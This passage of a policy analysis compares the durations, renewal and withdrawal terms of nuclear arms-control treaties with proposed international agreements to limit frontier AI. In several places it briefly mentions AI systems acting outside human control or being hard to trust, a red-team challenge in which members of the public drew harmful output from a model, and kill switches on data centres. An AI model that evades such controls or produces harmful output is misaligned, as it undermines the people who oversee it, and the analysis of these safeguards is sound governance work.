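Extending New START did not restore trust. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, though it promised to respect the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Russia had offered to observe the limits for one more year, but BASIC reports that the United States did not reciprocate.

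American officials argued that a treaty between two countries no longer suited the times. US Defense Department estimates cited by the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences put China's arsenal at around 200 warheads in 2019 and about 600 by the mid-2020s. In Koremenos's terms, this is the kind of change that makes a limited term useful, because governments can replace an outdated agreement. But the end date only gave them a chance to negotiate a replacement, and the limits lapsed when they failed to do so.

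### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was a political agreement between Iran, the five nuclear-weapon states, Germany and the European Union, and the UN Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231. Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons was permanent, but the specific limits were temporary. The cap on working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, was to last ten years. The caps on enrichment levels and the uranium stockpile were to last 15 years, and some monitoring up to 25. The resolution was to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the parties formally adopted the deal.

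Until then, a participant could restore the UN sanctions through a procedure known as "snapback". If it notified the Council that another participant was significantly failing to carry out the deal, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

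The 2015 Iran nuclear deal began to collapse long before its main limits were due to end. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, citing the end dates among the deal's faults, and Iran started to exceed the limits the following year. In 2020 the United States tried to restore UN sanctions through the deal's "snapback" procedure, but most members of the Security Council held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving.

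Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so under Resolution 2231 expired. They had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The Security Council failed to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, then another that would have allowed more time, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China called this unlawful and declared on 18 October that Resolution 2231 had expired.

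The end dates harmed the Iran nuclear deal by giving its American opponents an argument for leaving and by making the Europeans choose between using their power to restore sanctions and losing it. But Iran would probably never have accepted permanent limits, because the NPT allows enrichment under inspection and other non-nuclear states did not face the same restrictions.

### Leaving a permanent treaty

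The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had no end date. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it and gave up all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that the treaty did not restrain China, as they later did about New START. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. The United States had to give notice and state its reasons to end the INF Treaty, whereas New START expired without action by either government.

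North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, when the treaty still had an end date, but suspended the announcement one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, after the treaty had become permanent, it announced its withdrawal again and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear device in 2006. Neither the fixed-term treaty nor the permanent one restrained North Korea. Pilat writes that it left "without serious consequences", which fairly describes the response to the withdrawal itself, although the Security Council imposed sanctions after the test. No other state has left the treaty.

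| Agreement | Planned duration | In force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 25 years, then indefinite | Since 1970 | Continues, though North Korea announced its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 1972–2002 | Ended when the United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | Unlimited | 1988–2019 | Ended when the United States withdrew |
| START I | 15 years, plus optional five-year extensions | 1994–2009 | Expired without an extension and was replaced |
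| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 2011–2026 | Expired without a replacement |
| Iran nuclear deal | Limits ending in stages | 2015–2025 | Collapsed after the United States left and Iran exceeded the limits |

The two permanent treaties that ended each lasted about 30 years, twice as long as either START agreement, but this does not show that leaving out an end date doubles a treaty's life. The parties could have extended START I by five years at a time, but they let it expire while they negotiated its replacement. New START lasted as long as its terms allowed, and the Iran deal broke down mainly because one participant left.

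Governments also choose a treaty's length for reasons that affect how well it survives. If they distrust each other or expect conditions to change, they are more likely to want a short term, but their agreement would be fragile whatever its length. A state that expects to become more powerful has reason to avoid terms that make leaving difficult, according to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*. *Design in Context* (2014) argues that the success of earlier agreements between the same governments should influence the terms of new ones. Koremenos points out that a government may accept a permanent treaty because it is vague and requires little change. Such a treaty may last because its members have little reason to leave. Six agreements are far too few to separate these influences from the effect of an end date.

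The cases show that a powerful state can leave a permanent treaty, and that an end date can remove limits neither side has formally renounced. But they are a poor guide to a renewal vote on the NPT. Either party alone could prevent a further agreement after New START, and one permanent member of the Security Council could bring back the sanctions on Iran, whereas under majority voting it would have taken 96 governments to block the NPT's renewal. The closest precedent is the 1995 extension, but relations between the great powers were much better then than in 2022.

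## How long proposed AI agreements would last

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Researchers have drafted several such treaties but disagree about how long the limits should last, much as the NPT's parties did. Some want a halt with no end date, some want limits that apply only once a system looks dangerous, and others want a pause that ends or comes up for renewal on a set date.

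The AI measures that governments have already adopted do not stop anyone from building a more powerful system. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention has no end date. Under Article 35 any party may leave on about three months' notice without giving a reason, and under Article 28 an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. Each party reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms. It also created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first two meetings planned for 2026 and 2027. The panel and the dialogue impose no limits on states,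 so neither needs a withdrawal clause.

### A halt without an end date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Its 2025 paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards systems substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Article XV of the paper's draft agreement begins, "The Agreement shall be of unlimited duration."

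Scher and colleagues think the halt may have to last decades because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, meaning making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, they write, but "it also might not be enough". Governments would also need time to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. They therefore prefer an agreement designed for a long halt that leaders could later shorten. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes further and describes a moratorium that would last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries".

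A long halt needs stricter rules than a short one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of three every year. If that continued, the largest group of chips that inspectors could safely ignore would shrink about 240-fold in five years and nearly 60,000-fold in ten. Eventually, ordinary computers would be enough to develop dangerous AI. The draft agreement therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as large training runs.

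The halt's length also depends on who takes part. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. For this reason, the draft allows sanctions against non-members that try to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, military action.

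### Ending the halt

Supporters of a shorter pause complain that the MIRI draft has no plan for ending the halt. Article XV contains no test for lifting it. In the accompanying report, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions, including a field of alignment research with "a years-long track record of successfully solving alignment-related problems" and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also mention strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. An appendix sketches two final stages, in which the world first solves these problems and then builds superintelligence safely. But Scher and colleagues leave the details open and do not name anyone to certify that the conditions have been met.

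Part of this vagueness is deliberate. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also has unlimited duration. Agreeing on how AI development should resume would be "an extra difficult step", according to its notes. Governments could agree to stop a dangerous race while disagreeing about what should follow.

That is a good reason to leave the exit plan out of the first negotiation, but Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that an agreement without conditions for relaxing its limits may continue after the risks have been dealt with. In the MIRI draft, a fundamental change needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the halt in place after the other had decided it was safe to resume.

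### Limits that depend on the risk

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" under which government AI safety institutes would audit each model above a set threshold of computing power. Development of a model could continue unless the institutes found an unacceptable risk, in which case "states parties should ensure its development is paused".

Such a pause would have no set length. It would presumably last until the institutes were satisfied, though the proposal does not describe how they would lift it. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review are clearer about this. Cass-Beggs and colleagues, for example, would prohibit development above a certain level of risk "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available".

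The case for a conditional treaty is partly practical. Some of its measures, such as security audits, could begin soon, and the institutes could revise the threshold as the science improved. Heim and Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think thresholds may need revising as often as "every couple of months". Scholefield and colleagues also think the public and governments may act only after AI has caused concrete harm. A treaty that restricts only models judged dangerous requires less of governments that doubt the danger.

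The main objection is that the pause could come too late. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, and that governments must halt development before anyone trains such a system. Once one exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Scholefield and colleagues accept that the tests are immature, and quote the British institute's warning that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

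The proposed treaty addresses this by putting more of the burden on developers. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and could require a safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence. But this standard conflicts with the rule for pausing, which applies when the institutes determine that a model does pose such a risk. If the tests were inconclusive, development would seem to stop under the first standard but continue under the second. On the stricter reading, the treaty could produce a halt almost as open-ended as MIRI's, because nobody can currently give the assurance it requires.

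The listed provisions also omit the treaty's own duration and any procedure for amendment or withdrawal. Negotiators would probably add these. If they did not, the rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, would apply. The parties could end the treaty if they all agreed, but a single state could normally withdraw only if the parties had intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied a right to do so. The proposal is designed to be flexible, but it could therefore produce a treaty that is hard to leave.

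### A pause until 2040

The most detailed proposal with dates is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in its scenario *AI 2040*. The project is a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Gan (2026) summarises the timetable in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI systems match the best human experts, and resume in 2040. In the project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal.

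In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan but speaks only for himself, argues that the delay should last decades at most. He thinks the greatest danger of a longer delay is that the deal will collapse, as New START and the Iran nuclear deal did. Another is cheating. Under the plan's assumptions, inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and a secret project using the rest would need something over a decade to become decisive. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would improve until small, scattered computers were enough. Alexander also counts the dangers that advanced AI might help to prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

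*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues more strongly against a permanent pause, predicting that it would almost certainly collapse and that the race might then resume in worse political conditions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger, writing that keeping the agreement for as long as necessary "may not be practical" and that leaders might one day have to compare the risk of a secret project with the risk of ending the halt.

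Scher and colleagues disagree with Plan A more deeply about how the world should use the time. Plan A would let AI advance to the level of the best human experts, then set huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment under heavy guard. If that worked, the systems might do in a few years what would take human researchers decades. Scher and colleagues reply that such systems might not be able to solve the problem, and that people might not be able to trust or control them. They would stop AI's advance earlier, so they have to expect a longer wait.

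Plan A's date of 2040 is closer to a target than to an expiry date, because its supporters say it can move. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Alexander describes 2040 as a guess at when people might become very certain that AI systems were aligned. He would wait until 2100 to build superintelligence if those systems advised it. In the discussion of the announcement, one of the plan's authors wrote that Plan S, an alternative that aims for a much longer halt, "might even be better than Plan A".

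Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, raises the opposite problem, that even a five-year pause may be too long to sustain. Gan assumes that each country will keep to the pause only while it could detect a secret project by the other and respond in time. Chips continue to accumulate during the pause, so total computing power doubles every six months. Research capacity grows with the square root of computing power and doubles every year. By the end of the five years, computing power would have grown about a thousandfold and research capacity 32-fold. A country that cheated late in the pause would therefore advance much faster than one that cheated at the start.

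In Gan's example, one country begins the pause six months behind the other. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at once, but only 5.74 months if it cheated after two years. A shorter catch-up time leaves the other country less time to respond, so more monitoring is needed to deter cheating. Eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the value of the pause for one of the countries. This happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months.

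If the two countries also did matching safety research and could verify each other's work, the pause could hold until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would instead extend it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost would make it unworkable from the start. These figures all fall well short of the 60 months in Plan A. They depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they are not forecasts of when a real agreement would fail. The direction of the result is more credible than the dates, provided computing power keeps growing. A commenter on *AI 2040* favours restricting the supply of chips, which would slow that growth, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

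### A five-year term

Finke's proposal is the clearest example of a renewable term. It assumes that NATO's members and China agree to cap the computing power used to train an AI system. Finke writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years", and during that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

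The conditions for relaxing the cap would have to cover AI systems acting outside human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. Finke leaves them for later because nobody can yet specify how much progress would be enough. This approach follows the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research before they agreed on specific cuts. AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, so Finke would impose the cap at once and postpone only the conditions. The parties would have to approve those conditions, which would protect governments that found the organisation's proposals too strict or too lax.

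Finke also gives the main objections to a fixed term. Companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the last years preparing to expand, and lobbyists would know when to act. The parties could broaden the restrictions to cover such preparations, but that would make the agreement harder to enforce. The advantage of a fixed term is that a date is easy to verify, while governments could argue endlessly about whether AI had become safe. Finke regards a fixed term as a useful stopgap while the parties work out better conditions.

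The proposal is less clear about what would happen if the parties agreed on neither the conditions nor an extension. The cap would apparently lapse, since the agreement is supposed to end after five years. Finke does not say whether the parties could extend the agreement more than once.

### Review, amendment and withdrawal

Plan A is written as a scenario, but the other proposals can be compared by their terms.

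| Proposal | Review | Who must agree to change the main terms | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Conference every three years | The Executive Council, initially the United States and China | 12 months' notice, for "extraordinary events" |
| Related draft treaty | Conference every three years | Every party | 12 months' notice, for "extraordinary events" |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Institutes revise the threshold, with no set interval | Not specified | Not specified |
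| Five-year term (Finke) | Decision after five years | The parties, or possibly a designated group of them | 4 months' notice, for extraordinary events |

The two MIRI-style drafts take their review clause almost word for word from the NPT. Each review conference would examine whether "the purposes of the Preamble and the provisions of the Agreement are being realized". Scher and colleagues set the conferences three years apart, instead of the NPT's five, because AI changes quickly, and they think the interval may need to be even shorter. All parties would attend, but the conference could not change the agreement. Under Article XIV, "Amendments proposed by the Executive Council become effective upon consensus of the Executive Council." Other members could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to act on them.

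The related draft treaty gives every member a veto over amendments, which "are not ratified until accepted by all State Parties". If the Executive Council recommends a change, 90 days without an objection count as acceptance. According to the notes, this protects the limits from short-term pressure to weaken them. The protection is incomplete, because a majority of the council can change technical definitions and the numerical thresholds for training. The council has 15 members and a quorum of ten, so six votes could be enough. In the later MIRI agreement, a technical body makes such changes, subject to the council's veto. In an emergency, the body's director can change key thresholds alone, but according to MIRI's *Summary* the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

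Both drafts also use the NPT's test for withdrawal but attach much heavier consequences. During its 12 months' notice, a departing state would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. The other members would check that it was "unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems". If it later tried to build superintelligence, the others could still act against it, including with military force. Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one departure could restart the race.

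A powerful state might refuse to hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, citing North Korea's departure from the NPT. They suggest stronger measures that governments could adopt in advance, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or hardware that stops working unless several governments renew its licence.

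Finke's much shorter notice period is meant to protect the state that leaves. If a country outside the agreement began building enough computing capacity to catch up, members would need time to respond. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke sets the notice at four months, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements used for comparison. If no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

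## Sunset, renewal and review terms tested against the NPT record

Most proposed AI agreements would put the same limits on every member. The NPT did not, and an AI agreement might not either. Suppose a few leading states keep frontier AI and promise to develop it with restraint and share its benefits. The other members, the forgoing states, accept inspections and promise not to train frontier models.

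The closest published proposal is Forethought's working note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It proposes that the United States and eight allies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to its systems, could trade in AI products, and would share 10 per cent of the project's equity. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate those countries' sovereignty.

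*Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that the prospect of radical change gives governments a reason to agree in advance but also makes it harder for them to know what to agree on. Any such bargain would face this difficulty. Finke observes that researchers have given little attention to how limits on AI should end. The lessons drawn from the NPT for drafting such an agreement are therefore mostly inference.

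### Length of the first term

The NPT's 25-year first term worked well as a trial period, partly because nuclear arsenals changed slowly enough for reviews every five years to keep up. The two largest arsenals took 15 years, from 1970 to 1985, to grow by about two thirds.

AI is changing much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate held, the length would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months.

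| Interval | Doublings | Growth in task length | What an eight-hour task would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 | About 10-fold | Two working weeks |
| 3 years, the review interval in the MIRI drafts | 10 | About 1,000-fold | Four working years |
| 5 years, the interval between NPT reviews | 16.7 | About 100,000-fold | 400 working years |

This arithmetic illustrates the problem and is not a forecast, because small errors in the rate compound quickly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a 10 per cent change either way would put five-year growth anywhere between about 36,000-fold and 375,000-fold.

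*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI is also weaker at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

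An effective agreement would slow this growth but might not stop it. Finke points out that AI would keep improving under a cap on computing power because developers would find better data and algorithms. Governments would therefore need to revise the technical limits and the promised benefits at least once a year, probably more often.

For the agreement as a whole, a term longer than a year seems more workable, with frequent technical revisions like those that Scholefield and colleagues propose. The NPT's parties spent two years preparing for a single decision on duration, and at METR's rate the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold in that time. Under a one-year treaty, governments would have to start negotiating renewal before they knew how the treaty was working, and companies would have reason to prepare for its end from the first day.

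The first term could instead be tied to an event. Forethought proposes an interim treaty, with definitive terms due five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. This would adjust the term to the pace of AI, but somebody would have to declare that AGI had arrived, a decision Forethought would leave to an expert committee if necessary. A leading state that liked the interim terms would have a reason to deny that it had reached AGI, though it could not delay the renegotiation beyond 2045. The NPT's drafters avoided such disputes by choosing a date.

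### The default outcome

The NPT's parties never settled what would happen if the 1995 conference failed to decide, and the non-nuclear states' leverage depended partly on what others expected to happen in that case. An AI agreement should state what happens if its parties fail to decide, because governments would have even less time to argue about it.

A lapse would also favour the states that were already ahead. If the NPT had ended, many non-nuclear states would have needed years to build enrichment plants. After an AI agreement lapsed, the forgoing states would also need time to acquire chips, data centres and experienced researchers, while the leading states would already have them and could begin larger training runs at once. A delay to the renewal conference, like the pandemic's delay to the NPT review conference, could give the leading states a long head start. This is a strong argument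 for keeping the limits in force by default.

Finke describes a different default in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and their guns. After about 14 years, any party could end the treaty for everyone with two years' notice and no stated reason. Japan eventually did. A similar clause in an AI agreement would let the state most eager to race release all the others from their limits.

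Continuing everything by default has a drawback too, because it rewards whichever side the existing terms favour. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes this effect in Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite system. The interim agreements gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. Talks on definitive terms began in 1969, but those terms took effect only in 1973. In an AI agreement, a four-year delay could matter more than anything the other members gained from the final terms.

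### Who must gather the majority

In 1995 the supporters of making the NPT permanent had to win a majority of all the parties, so they lobbied undecided governments and accepted some new commitments. The side that needs a majority must do most of the persuading and has more reason to make concessions. This suggests that the leading AI states should have to win the votes to renew an AI treaty.

But the nuclear-weapon states wanted the NPT to continue, and a leading AI state might not want limits on its own development to continue. Suppose an AI agreement has 60 members and needs 31 votes for renewal. A leading state that wanted the agreement to lapse would need only 30 members, including itself, not to vote for renewal. In 1995 the United States used money and diplomacy to bring governments to the conference, and a powerful state could use the same means to keep governments away from a renewal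 vote.

The rule should therefore depend on what the members are voting on. Keeping the leading states' special rights should require a majority vote, and so should lifting the common limits. Only the states that forgo the special rights should vote on whether to keep them, since the leading states would always vote yes.

Leading states might refuse to give every country one vote. Under Forethought's proposal, for example, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. If renewal counted as an ordinary decision, the states that had agreed to forgo the technology would have no leverage over it.

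Intelsat's founders reached a compromise under which the United States needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes, including some European support, for 14 kinds of important decision. If members could not agree within 60 days, the extra share needed for certain urgent decisions, such as budgets and launches, fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan could together supply that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. An AI agreement could use a falling threshold for urgent safety measures, but it would be a poor choice for renewing the leading states' rights, because those states could wait for the threshold to fall.

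Votes may also matter less than control of the supply chain. Scher and colleagues note that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines critical for producing advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the main processors used in AI chips. The NPT's non-nuclear states had no comparable leverage over the nuclear-weapon states' arsenals. Forethought suggests that supplier countries could threaten to withhold chips or equipment to win a share in governing AI. Most forgoing states could not make that threat themselves, so they would need the suppliers' support.

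### What leading states owe before renewal

The test ban was the only disarmament measure promised in 1995 that had a deadline, and the only major one that negotiators completed on time. An AI agreement should therefore list what the leading states must deliver, with deadlines that fall before the renewal decision.

Benefits are easier to define than restraint. The leading states could promise a stated amount of computing, money or access to their models. But access to a particular model would soon lose much of its value, because at METR's rate the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow about threefold in six months. The promise should therefore cover the leading states' best systems, for example by giving the other states access to any model within six months of its first use.

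Restraint needs a test that is both accurate and easy to verify, but Finke finds that these qualities usually conflict. Companies with money at stake would also try to pass the test, whatever its purpose.

Finke gives an example of how a test can mislead. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful material in ten test cases, and none succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If the agreement had required only the first test, a leading state could have claimed that it had met its obligation.

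If renewing an AI agreement required a period without AI accidents, anyone who wanted to prevent renewal could deliberately cause an accident. Making renewal depend on outsiders is also risky. The test ban treaty, for example, cannot enter into force without states that never joined the NPT. Renewal of an AI agreement should depend only on things the leading states can do themselves.

Even clear promises may be hard to enforce. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the law of AI agreements, warns that states lagging in AI may doubt promises to share benefits, because a leading state could break them as its advantage grew. The article proposes that governments use AI agents built to refuse any instruction that would violate a chosen treaty, and suggests that such agents could make benefit-sharing promises nearly irrevocable. It acknowledges that building AI that reliably obeys a set of constraints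 is difficult. The other members would also have to check that a leading state was using only such agents.

A simpler method would be to require the leading states to provide the benefits in advance. They could place money with a neutral institution or build data centres in the forgoing states, so that the benefits did not depend entirely on the leading states' later goodwill. The nuclear-weapon states could not have given disarmament to a neutral institution to hold, but they could have dismantled some weapons before the vote.

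### Which parts expire

The NPT's duration clause applied to the whole treaty, so non-nuclear states could not threaten the nuclear-weapon states' privileges without also threatening their own security. An AI agreement could instead make inspections and the ban on dangerous development permanent, but have the leading states' exemption from the ban expire unless the other states renewed it.

Forethought uses Intelsat to show that a leading state can agree to lose its privileges. The definitive agreements capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. They also required COMSAT, the American company that had managed the satellites, to hand over that role by 1979. The United States had accepted in 1964 that it might later get weaker terms, because it wanted a quick agreement and cared most about early decisions, especially the choice of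 satellite. It also needed other countries to provide radio frequencies and ground stations.

The comparison has an important weakness. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the allies could count on a stronger bargaining position later. Forethought warns that if American dominance in AI grows instead, the United States may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for control at the start. But the United States depends more on its allies for AI chips than it did for satellites.

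*Thoughts on AGI and world government* also recommends an "explicitly interim and time-bound arrangement" for the first project to build AGI, because a project with such powerful technology might become a world government in practice. This concern supports an expiry date for the leading states' powers, but not for the safety rules that apply to everyone.

The drafters would also have to choose privileges that can be ended in practice. A right to keep a trained AI model would be harder to end than a right to keep warheads, which inspectors can count and watch workers dismantle, because a state can secretly copy the model. It would be easier to end the right to train larger models or run them in big data centres, because inspectors can monitor the chips.

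Forethought suggests two measures to stop the United States from seizing control of the project, and these could also help enforce an expiry date. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could use it. Forgoing states would benefit directly only if they held some of the switches or keys themselves. Leading states would probably resist that, because a hostile government could then help shut down systems their economies relied on.

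### When expiry helps the strongest state

Opponents of permanence in 1995 assumed that the nuclear-weapon states would lose something if the NPT ended. In the invented bargaining example, those states likewise lose 10 units if the treaty collapses. A leading AI state might instead expect to gain 2 units from the end of an agreement because it thought it would win the race that followed. It would then refuse any concession that left it worse off, however likely a collapse was, because the forgoing states would be threatening it with an outcome it wanted.

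The danger would be greatest if rivals had used the treaty's term to prepare to race. Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries were ready to race when the limits ended, neither could safely wait to see what the other did, and the states that had forgone development would have helped start a race they could not enter.

Scher and colleagues would reduce this danger by letting their agreement's Executive Council cap the number of AI chips that members make each year. Members could replace old chips but not build up a stockpile to use after leaving. The cap would also reduce what a member could gain by waiting for an expiry date. They are especially concerned that a state could join, build its own chip industry under the agreement's protection and then withdraw, so they would control chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips.

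A leading state would want the limits to continue if its government believed that uncontrolled AI might kill its own citizens, much as the nuclear-weapon states wanted the NPT to continue. A weaker leading state might also fear losing the race and join the forgoing states in demanding renewal. The value of an end date therefore depends heavily on how dangerous leading states think AI is and how likely they think they are to win. Those beliefs could change during the term, so a threat to let the agreement lapse might be credible when governments sign it but useless by the time it expires.

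### An undelivered benefit in year three

In the agreement described earlier, four leading states promise 56 forgoing states 100 units of computing access by the end of year three. They deliver only 30 and say security concerns prevent them from providing the rest. Three designs would give the forgoing states different ways to respond.

| Design | What the forgoing states can threaten | What they risk by doing it | Who gains leverage |
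|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent agreement with reviews | Public criticism and less cooperation | Weaker inspections, if they withhold cooperation | The leading states |
| Five-year term with renewal by vote | To let the whole agreement end in two years | The limits on everyone else | The forgoing states if every leading state fears a race; otherwise the strongest state |
| Permanent ban and inspections, with leading states' privileges expiring after five years | To end the leading states' exemption | Future benefits, or a leading state's withdrawal | The forgoing states, if they can enforce the expiry |

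Under the permanent agreement, the forgoing states could demand an explanation at a review conference. They might win another promise, as the non-nuclear states did in 2000, but they could not make the leading states keep it. They could also refuse stricter inspections, as some non-nuclear states have refused the Additional Protocol. The leading states could still keep their exemption and the computing they had not delivered. Each year of delay would probably widen their advantage and make the next complaint easier to ignore.

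Renewal by vote would give the forgoing states a real deadline. If all four leading states feared an uncontrolled race, they would have two years to deliver the missing 70 units before they needed the forgoing states' votes. But the forgoing states would also have to be willing to lose the agreement, and the weakest of them might find that threat hard to make. If the strongest leading state preferred to race, it could deliberately withhold the benefits, let the angry forgoing states end the agreement, and perhaps avoid the blame.

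With expiring privileges, the leading states would need the votes of 29 of the 56 forgoing states to keep their exemption. If they failed, they would be bound by the same ban as everyone else, and inspections would continue. The forgoing states would lose any benefits that depended on further frontier development, but they would not release their neighbours from the ban, so their threat to refuse renewal would be more credible than a threat to end the whole agreement.

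Even so, the leading states could secure renewal by giving 29 of the 56 governments generous access in return for their votes and giving the other 27 nothing more. The NPT's non-nuclear states faced a similar problem in 1995, when supporters of permanence approached them one at a time. The agreement could prevent such selective deals by forbidding a renewal vote until the leading states had delivered the promised benefits to every forgoing state in good standing.

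A smaller penalty might also work better than ending the whole exemption at once. For example, the leading states could lose 70 per cent of their permitted training capacity until they delivered the missing 70 units. The forgoing states would be more likely to impose a reversible penalty, and the leading states would have less reason to leave over it.

No voting rule can keep a powerful state in an agreement it has decided to abandon. A leading state could withdraw, or ignore the expiry and keep training. The forgoing states would then need the help of chip suppliers and of the other leading states, whose own exemptions would depend on the forgoing states' votes. The leading states would also anticipate this during negotiations, and might refuse to sign unless they could keep their privileges for longer or needed something from the other members that they could not get alone.
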